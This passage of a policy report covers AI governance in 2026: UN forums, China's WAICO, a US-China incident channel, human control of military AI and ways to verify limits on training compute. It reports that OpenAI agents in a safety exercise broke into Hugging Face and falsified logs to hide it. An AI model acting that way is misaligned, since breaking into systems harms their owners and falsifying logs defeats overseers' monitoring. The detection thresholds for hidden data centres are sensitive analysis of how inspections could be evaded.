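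Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six results for the first two sessions, including a framework for evaluating frontier models and a mechanism to make national rules compatible. The Geneva meeting ended instead with a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, which may explain why human rights appear as an area of agreement although many speakers had not mentioned them.

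A second session in New York in May 2027 could still produce one of the six results. But participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has given the Dialogue a mandate for only that one further session, whereas the panel has three years. Several of them saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

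### China's new organisation

Ten days after the Dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

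Stan (2026) calls the agreement a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. But its aims are general, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They are to promote cooperation and to make sure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Nothing made public so far obliges members to test models, report accidents or accept inspections.

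The entertainment site Supercar Blondie lists 29 member countries, which matches the official number and includes the members that Xinhua named. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Russia, but not the United States, India or any EU member. Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS with China, are also absent. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described the organisation as mostly an exercise in optics with few African members. The claim about African membership seems wrong, because ten of the 29 listed countries are African.

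WAICO members have not had to choose a side. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica within a month, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes. If WAICO ever adopts technical tests, Kenya could be a useful link between the two groups.

The United States would be unlikely to join any global AI body, especially one in Shanghai. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. European governments object less to global bodies in principle, but they already have their own treaty and would have little reason to let China host one. India competes with China for leadership of developing countries.

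WAICO gives Russia partners that it can't find in Western forums. Russia and China had already endorsed the BRICS leaders' statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, which put the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI and benefit from it. BRICS has no body that checks whether its members act on such statements.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose binding rules on AI, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its resolutions. At its first meeting on AI, in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while Russia doubted that anyone knew enough about AI to treat it as a threat to stability.

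On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council, chaired by France, heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and from Bengio, who called the dangers of AI "real and imminent". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei of Anthropic proposed "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer, wanted better disclosure of incidents but thought the unequal distribution of powerful AI was a bigger risk than its power.

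Governments then restated their differences. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted each country to build its own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. France wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Council held a briefing and did not vote. The next day Trump received Xi in Washington, where the two governments could discuss an incident channel without the other members.

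### Blockades and global bodies

Chinese officials and scholars think American technology controls undermine the rules that global governance needs. In his 2023 initiative, Xi opposed "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls and "technological blockades" have not stopped AI from spreading, but have made countries less willing and able to deal with its risks together. It proposes a UN-centred system that borrows from nuclear inspections, climate science reviews and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) binding rulings on disputes.

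Trade provides the best evidence for this view. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about the first American chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO could not judge matters of national security. Even without this objection, China could not expect a final ruling, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 after Washington blocked the appointment of new judges. If one power decides for itself when trade rules apply, others have reason to doubt that it would respect rules on AI.

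The record supports the rest of the argument less well. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls, and co-sponsored the American resolution the following March. China has also restricted trade itself. The WTO ruled in 2014 that China's export limits on rare earths broke the rules, and its October 2025 controls, now suspended, would apply to goods made in other countries. According to Just Security, Beijing's support for multilateral cooperation took shape in opposition to American export controls. That support may also be sincere, but it commits China to little while the texts are voluntary.

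The American objection is partly about power, because the leading country has more to lose from common limits than its rivals do. The day before the Council's briefing, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States led China "by a lot". Officials also object on principle, fearing that a global body would be slow, that American voters could not remove its members, and that governments that censor their citizens would help write its rules. The last fear has some basis, since China and Russia both judge models by political and moral standards at home.

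Still, few of the UN texts would create anything like the body that Washington opposes. The scientific panel has no power to regulate, and a country could accept a common test for biological risks without letting other governments decide what a chatbot says about history. The American argument is much stronger against a world licensing agency than against shared evidence.

### Why the texts are weak

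One possible explanation is rival claims to sovereignty, which would lead governments to accept texts that leave their authority intact and resist those that give outsiders a say. The New Delhi declaration, the 2024 resolutions and the exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty fit this pattern. Russia gave a clear example in September 2024, when it proposed an amendment to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. The amendment opposed UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it and adopted the Compact. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes that China also uses the language of sovereignty to support state control while taking part in multilateral forums.

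Sovereignty does not fully explain the American refusals. The United States refused the Paris statement even though the statement gave nobody authority over it. It also endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts on military AI but rejected the 2026 one after a change of government, although its claims to sovereignty had not changed. Some of the refusals probably reflect the Trump administration's dislike of a forum or of words such as "inclusive".

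The other explanation is that the agenda is too broad. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". When one text has to cover jobs, energy, languages, children and catastrophic risks, each gets a sentence or two. This explanation fits the summits well. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the agenda grew and the number of signatories rose from 29 to almost 90, while the promises about frontier models became vaguer.

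Narrow agendas have not produced strong agreements either. The military summits covered one subject and still lost signatories as the text became more detailed. The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI risks and produced no obligations. The Council of Europe treaty is both broad and binding, though its negotiators were mostly European democracies with similar laws.

The two explanations seem to account for different weaknesses. A broad agenda leaves little room for safety in the text, and governments protecting their sovereignty refuse outside checks on what they promise. Amodei's narrow agreements would therefore solve only the first problem. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons might well win support from all four powers, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors. Its members negotiated over an inspection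 system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose defence research and trade secrets without catching violators.

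## Direct talks between Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The Trump administration rejects a global body for AI, but it has been willing to discuss the technology's dangers one-on-one with China. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss them in 2024, under Joe Biden. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, and in September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Russia is not part of either. It joined the two powers for a summit in Shenzhen in November, where the three leaders left AI out of their declaration. The EU attended none of these meetings.

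The American and Chinese accounts of the same meeting often differ:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | candid talks on AI risks, with concern about Chinese misuse | constructive talks, with a protest against American technology restrictions | any follow-up |
| Lima, November 2024 | people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | the same | how either side would show that it complies |
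| Washington, September 2026 | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | an intergovernmental AI dialogue and an incident channel | which incidents count and who handles them |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | people must take part in major military decisions | AI must stay under human control | whether the military promise has a text |

### Geneva and Lima

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

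In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, so each can hold the other to it. The promise was easy to make, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. It also covers only the final decision, so an army could still let AI analyse radar signals and recommend a launch, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information to rely on.

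### From Beijing to Washington

It is hard to tell how much of the 2026 agreement dates from the Beijing summit in May. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the May and September summits together, including better communication on AI-related risks and new bodies for trade and investment.

In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents probably made the talks more urgent and specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects,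 according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But the two governments had discussed AI before the break-in, so it cannot be the only reason for the talks.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for that month's summit. Bessent called the talks on trade and AI successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Five days later the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

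China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The two governments also differ over the dialogue's purpose. Bessent describes it as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. The Trump administration opposes giving the UN that role, so the dialogue is more likely to last if it is limited to accidents.

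### Who would send a warning

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, and officials were preparing its next round within the framework of the trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government has publicly named an office to run the channel. Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva.

Putting the dialogue under Bessent and He has the advantage that they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But a finance minister and a vice premier do not have time to study server logs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. In Washington the obvious candidate is CAISI, the government's testing centre. China's closest counterpart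 is an association of universities and research bodies, so Beijing might have to choose a ministry or regulator instead.

The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Bessent said on 10 November the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The White House had set no date for it to start operating, according to InfoCom.

A direct line between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a direct line had linked the two ministries since 2008. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that will depend partly on whether both governments treat answering it as routine rather than as a favour.

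### What would trigger a warning

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for example if an AI system attacked a hospital's computers by accident and forced it to close. The choice matters, because the two tests give different results for the same events:

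| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | warn | probably no warning |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government portal | no warning | probably no warning |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital (invented) | warn | warn |

Triolo's test would produce more warnings, including some about break-ins that affected only American companies, which Washington might be reluctant to report to Beijing. Chan's test would spare both sides this embarrassment, but a government might not know how serious the harm was until it was too late for a warning to help.

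Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments are unlikely to give notice of their own attacks, so warnings about deliberate attacks would mostly concern criminals and terrorists. Sisson thinks both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971, to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Their threshold was easier to define, because a nuclear detonation is easier to recognise than an AI model that has escaped control.

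Before the November round, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. This goes well beyond a telephone line, and penalties for not reporting would make the channel more like a treaty, which Trump would be unlikely to accept.

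### Getting the information to the channel

Triolo's first condition is that both countries require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government cannot share information it does not have. US federal law does not require this of frontier developers. California law does, but the reports go to the state. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to report to their own boards. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but this would not necessarily cover a model that behaved dangerously without causing a cyber incident.

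The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to identify an attacker even when a company cooperates. AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. If the target had been a Chinese company, it would have been a week before Washington could give Beijing a useful explanation.

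During such a delay, a channel could increase suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. If none arrives, it rises to about 82 per cent, so an accident that the developer has not yet noticed would look very much like an attack.

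If Washington could warn Beijing after only 20 per cent of accidents and Beijing knew this, silence would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that an incident was an attack only to about 53 per cent, and a warning would lower it only to about 33 per cent. An unreliable channel is therefore less misleading when both sides know it is unreliable, but it also reassures them less. Domestic reporting duties would make warnings more reliable, and the two governments would also need to tell each other how long an investigation normally takes.

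The content of a warning is also sensitive. To stop an AI agent, Chinese engineers might need to know which internet addresses it uses and which software flaw it exploits. But American officials might fear that China's intelligence services would use the same flaw before everyone had fixed it. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Chinese officials have similar reasons not to show Washington how their hospitals or power grids are protected. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how both sides protect such information.

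One solution would be to split a warning into two parts. The first could say that the agent was American, that its actions were unintended and that the developer was trying to stop it. The second could give the technical details once engineers had fixed the flaw. Officials would still lose time waiting for the details, but they would know sooner that they were probably not under attack.

### Shenzhen and the military promise

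Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Global Times (2026) reports that the Chinese account quotes Xi as saying the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This describes what Xi wants, not what both leaders promised. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Xi's statement also does not mention military limits. The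 Lima promise was narrower, but both governments had published it.

Bessent's wording was also inconsistent. His first formula covers "any" military decision, but he also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors react too slowly. A promise covering any decision would forbid this, while one about launching major operations would not.

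Even the weaker promise does not specify how much a person has to do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If an AI system proposed 200 targets and an officer had an hour to review them, the officer would have 18 seconds for each. That would satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, but it would hardly amount to control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is similarly open to interpretation.

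Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. American commanders face the same pressure, and each army has more reason to speed up if it thinks the other is doing so. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance.

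Trump said he and Xi agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have changed his mind, but at the APEC summit he still called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

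### The test of the chip rule

The American rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, the official responsible for the AI dialogue, had therefore helped tighten the restrictions that China most dislikes.

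Beijing could have responded by suspending the dialogue, as it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Instead, Xi went ahead with the meeting and raised AI safety himself. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

This suggests that chip restrictions and AI talks can coexist, at least for a while. But it was an easy test, because Xi had other reasons not to cancel. He was hosting APEC and wanted to show that he could bring the American and Russian presidents together. Kuo Yu-jen, of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thinks that Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, the talks survived partly because they required little of China. They also required little of the United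 States, which tightened its chip controls without giving up anything in the dialogue.

The November round would have been a better test because it was a working meeting with less ceremony. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the round took place. A short delay would not mean that the talks had failed, but if the round took place without any public account, it would be harder to judge whether the channel was making progress.

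Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Abiri's essay also proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This could prevent incidents instead of only reporting them, but it would be much harder because they would have to discuss tests that each side considers sensitive, and China's tests include political content.

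Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who supports the chip controls, thinks September's limited results may already be near the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Relations could soon come under more strain, because Washington is considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

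### What Russia gained

The first summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents produced a four-point declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it.

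That promise could naturally have repeated what Biden and Xi said in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons and extended it to Russia. Perhaps nobody proposed this, or one of the three objected. The planned nuclear dialogue could still take it up. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, but a promise of human control would not require it to give up any weapons.

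Vladimir Putin gained standing more than practical benefits. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status". The declaration's passage on immunity also suits him, because the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023. But Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. It offers Russia no relief from sanctions, so Sber and Yandex still have to get their chips through third countries.

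Russia is also outside the AI incident channel. Washington and Beijing have less reason to include it than to include each other, because its developers are far behind. But an American or Chinese AI agent that got into Russian military networks could cause a crisis even if Russia's models are weak. Washington and Moscow have older lines for such emergencies. In 2013 they agreed on one for cyber incidents, which the Obama administration used in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. They could use those contacts to discuss AI, though neither he nor the declaration promised that they would.

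### What the EU misses

While the three presidents met, European allies gathered in Berlin. The Shenzhen summit had already raised fears that the three powers would make decisions affecting Ukraine without consulting Kyiv or Europe, according to Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026). In AI, the EU's problem is more practical. If Washington warned Beijing about an agent that was also attacking European hospitals, no agreement so far would oblige either to tell Brussels. The EU would also have no say in which incidents were serious enough to report, although the models involved might be on sale in its market.

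The EU's absence is also a disadvantage for the United States and China. The AI Act already obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which is the kind of domestic duty Triolo considers necessary for a channel. European officials are therefore gaining experience that the American federal government lacks in setting thresholds and handling reports. Washington could use this experience without giving Brussels a seat in the talks, for example by comparing incident definitions through the network of testing institutes, to which both belong.

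If the channel included more governments, more people could leak the details of an unrepaired software flaw, and agreeing on a threshold would take longer. The US–China channel also includes the two countries with the most advanced developers. But the breach in Australia shows that an incident can begin with an American model and harm a country outside the talks. Such countries would need a warning from the developer or from Washington, and the channel, as announced, provides for neither.

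## What a verifiable agreement would need

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on each government's word, which may be enough for a telephone line. But a government that gives up something more valuable, such as the right to train a stronger model, will want evidence that its rival has done the same. In the game of restraint, the risk of detection made cheating unattractive. The table ranks four possible agreements by how much they demand.

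| Agreement | What each side gives up | What the other side must check | Available means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | some secrecy about accidents | that no serious incident went unreported | its own records of attacks, developers' reports, questions afterwards |
| Shared test methods | some freedom to choose its own tests | that results match, and that developers release the model they tested | both sides repeat the test; digital fingerprints of models |
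| Human control of nuclear and military decisions | some speed | what software does inside command systems | published doctrine, exercises, intelligence |
| Limits on training | possibly the lead in AI | that nobody trains above the limit anywhere | declarations, chip registers, power use, inspections, checks on chips |

A commitment to warn other countries about AI incidents would need the least checking. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers leaves traces there, so a government that hides the accident risks discovery. But if an accident stays inside the developer's network, other countries have no such evidence to find.

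Two governments can check a shared test by running it on the same open-weight model. With a closed model, they also need to know that the developer tested the version it later released. The developer could publish a hash, a short string computed from the model's parameters that changes if any parameter changes. Inspectors could compare hashes without learning the parameters. But a hash would not reveal that the developer had since given the model new tools, which can make it more dangerous.

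The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep nuclear weapons under human control is the hardest to check. An officer may press the same button whether he has thought for ten minutes or simply approves whatever the computer recommends. Inspectors would have to examine command software, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

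### Checking what chips do

Proposals to verify limits on training concentrate on compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives two reasons: frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, and governments can track the hardware or modify its design. It is also harder to hide 100,000 chips, which need a building and a power supply, than a stolen algorithm that fits on a memory stick.

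*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the developer produced its declared models in the way it claims, whether those models and their data comply with the rules, whether the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. Strong checks on three of these do not make up for a weak fourth, because a cheat would exploit the weakest check.

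Governments would first declare their data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors who then found an undeclared site could report a breach without having to prove what the site had computed.

A chip register would record each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because the essential parts come from so few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three makers of fast memory. A register agreed between Washington and Beijing would therefore need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, as well as inspectors at the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. It would also have to include chips already in use, and owners of smuggled chips would have the strongest reasons not to declare them.

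Inspectors could count the declared chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that this could start immediately, provided governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely by signing a message from a server at a known place. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip cannot be more than 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

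Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to check what the chips compute. They can use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did from the electricity it used, and compare that with the declared work. Devices on the network cables could also monitor for the constant exchange of data that large training runs need.

Inspectors could check declared training runs by repeating part of them. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and give inspectors their hashes. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, rerun the training for each one and see whether the results match the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. If it had falsified only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 6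 per cent.

Baker and colleagues also want whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

### How long a forbidden run would take

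Suppose an agreement forbids training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company secretly uses 100,000 chips, each of which could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they deliver 35 per cent of their peak:

**100,000 × 0.35 × 10¹⁵ = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second**

**10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days**

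Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and a server full of B200s draws about 1.4 times as much power as one full of H100s. The table assumes 1 kilowatt for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, and the same 35 per cent for both chips. The last column uses 10²⁴ operations, a much lower limit that some researchers propose.

| Site | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
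|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 100,000 B200s | 140 MW | 13 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 331 days | 3.3 days |
| 7,100 B200s | 10 MW | 186 days | 1.9 days |

Faster chips give inspectors less time to catch a run. If inspectors made unannounced visits at random, once every 30 days on average, they would have a 67 per cent chance of arriving during the 33-day run but only a 36 per cent chance during the 13-day one. The company could instead keep to 33 days and use 40,000 B200s, which would need 56 megawatts instead of 100. With a limit of 10²⁴, occasional visits would be almost useless, because a run at a large declared data centre could exceed the limit overnight. Inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously.

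Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability, historically by about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, the 10-megawatt site with B200s could match the capability of today's 10²⁶ run in about three weeks instead of six months. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties to an agreement would have to lower its limit repeatedly and monitor ever smaller sites.

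Smaller sites are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open sources, mainly satellite images, still reveal most sites of about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them, because a building of about 2,000 square metres with a row of cooling towers looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably see more than academic researchers.

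Deliberate concealment makes a site of any size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for.

An Indian company sent Dell servers to Russia in 2024. If they held nearly 8,900 H100s and Russia put them all in one place, the site would draw about 9 megawatts, just below the size that satellites can reliably detect. It would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations but less than four days to perform 10²⁴. A high limit on operations is therefore easier to enforce against hidden sites, while a low one prevents a larger number of dangerous models if inspectors can enforce it.

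### Inspection and sovereignty

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they require. A country can use satellites and intelligence without the other side's consent. It needs that consent to send inspectors, and it needs an agreement about the hardware itself to use monitoring features in chips. Each step gives outsiders more evidence and leaves the monitored government with less control.

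Foreign inspectors in a data centre might learn how the developer trains its models, whose data it holds or which military projects use the machines. Their reports could also help an enemy choose targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, and also points to the difficulty of proving a negative. However many inspections find no breach, a hidden data centre could still exist, so a suspicious government can always ask for more access.

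The four powers would object to inspections for different reasons. Chinese officials might fear that American inspectors would pass on information for use in export controls. American companies would fear for their trade secrets. EU members have some experience of shared inspection, having long admitted Euratom inspectors to their civil nuclear plants, but those inspectors do not work for rivals. Russia would have to reveal chips that it obtained in breach of sanctions. Exempting military sites would make an agreement easier to sign, but an exempt site with 100,000 chips would make the limit meaningless.

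Some designs try to show inspectors only whether a party complied. Inspectors could rerun the chosen training intervals on a small cluster inside the developer's country instead of taking the developer's data away. Both governments would examine the machines beforehand and cut them off from outside networks, and the cluster would report only "match" or "no match". The monitoring devices on network cables could similarly analyse traffic inside a sealed box and raise an alarm if it did not fit the declared work.

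The United States and China would both have to trust the monitoring equipment. China would have little reason to believe an American chip's report about itself, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues think that separate devices, vetted by both sides, could be fitted to chips already in use, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has yet shown that such devices could withstand a state determined to deceive them.

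### The nuclear record

Arms control offers one encouraging precedent. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. They could X-ray part of a missile canister to check that the missile inside was not a banned one. This let the Soviet Union show that it was complying without handing over a missile's design.

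The analogy with AI has limits. The X-ray worked because the banned missile had a different shape from the permitted one, whereas the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Models are also easier to copy than warheads, and the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds those lessons more useful for warnings and concepts than for institutions to copy.

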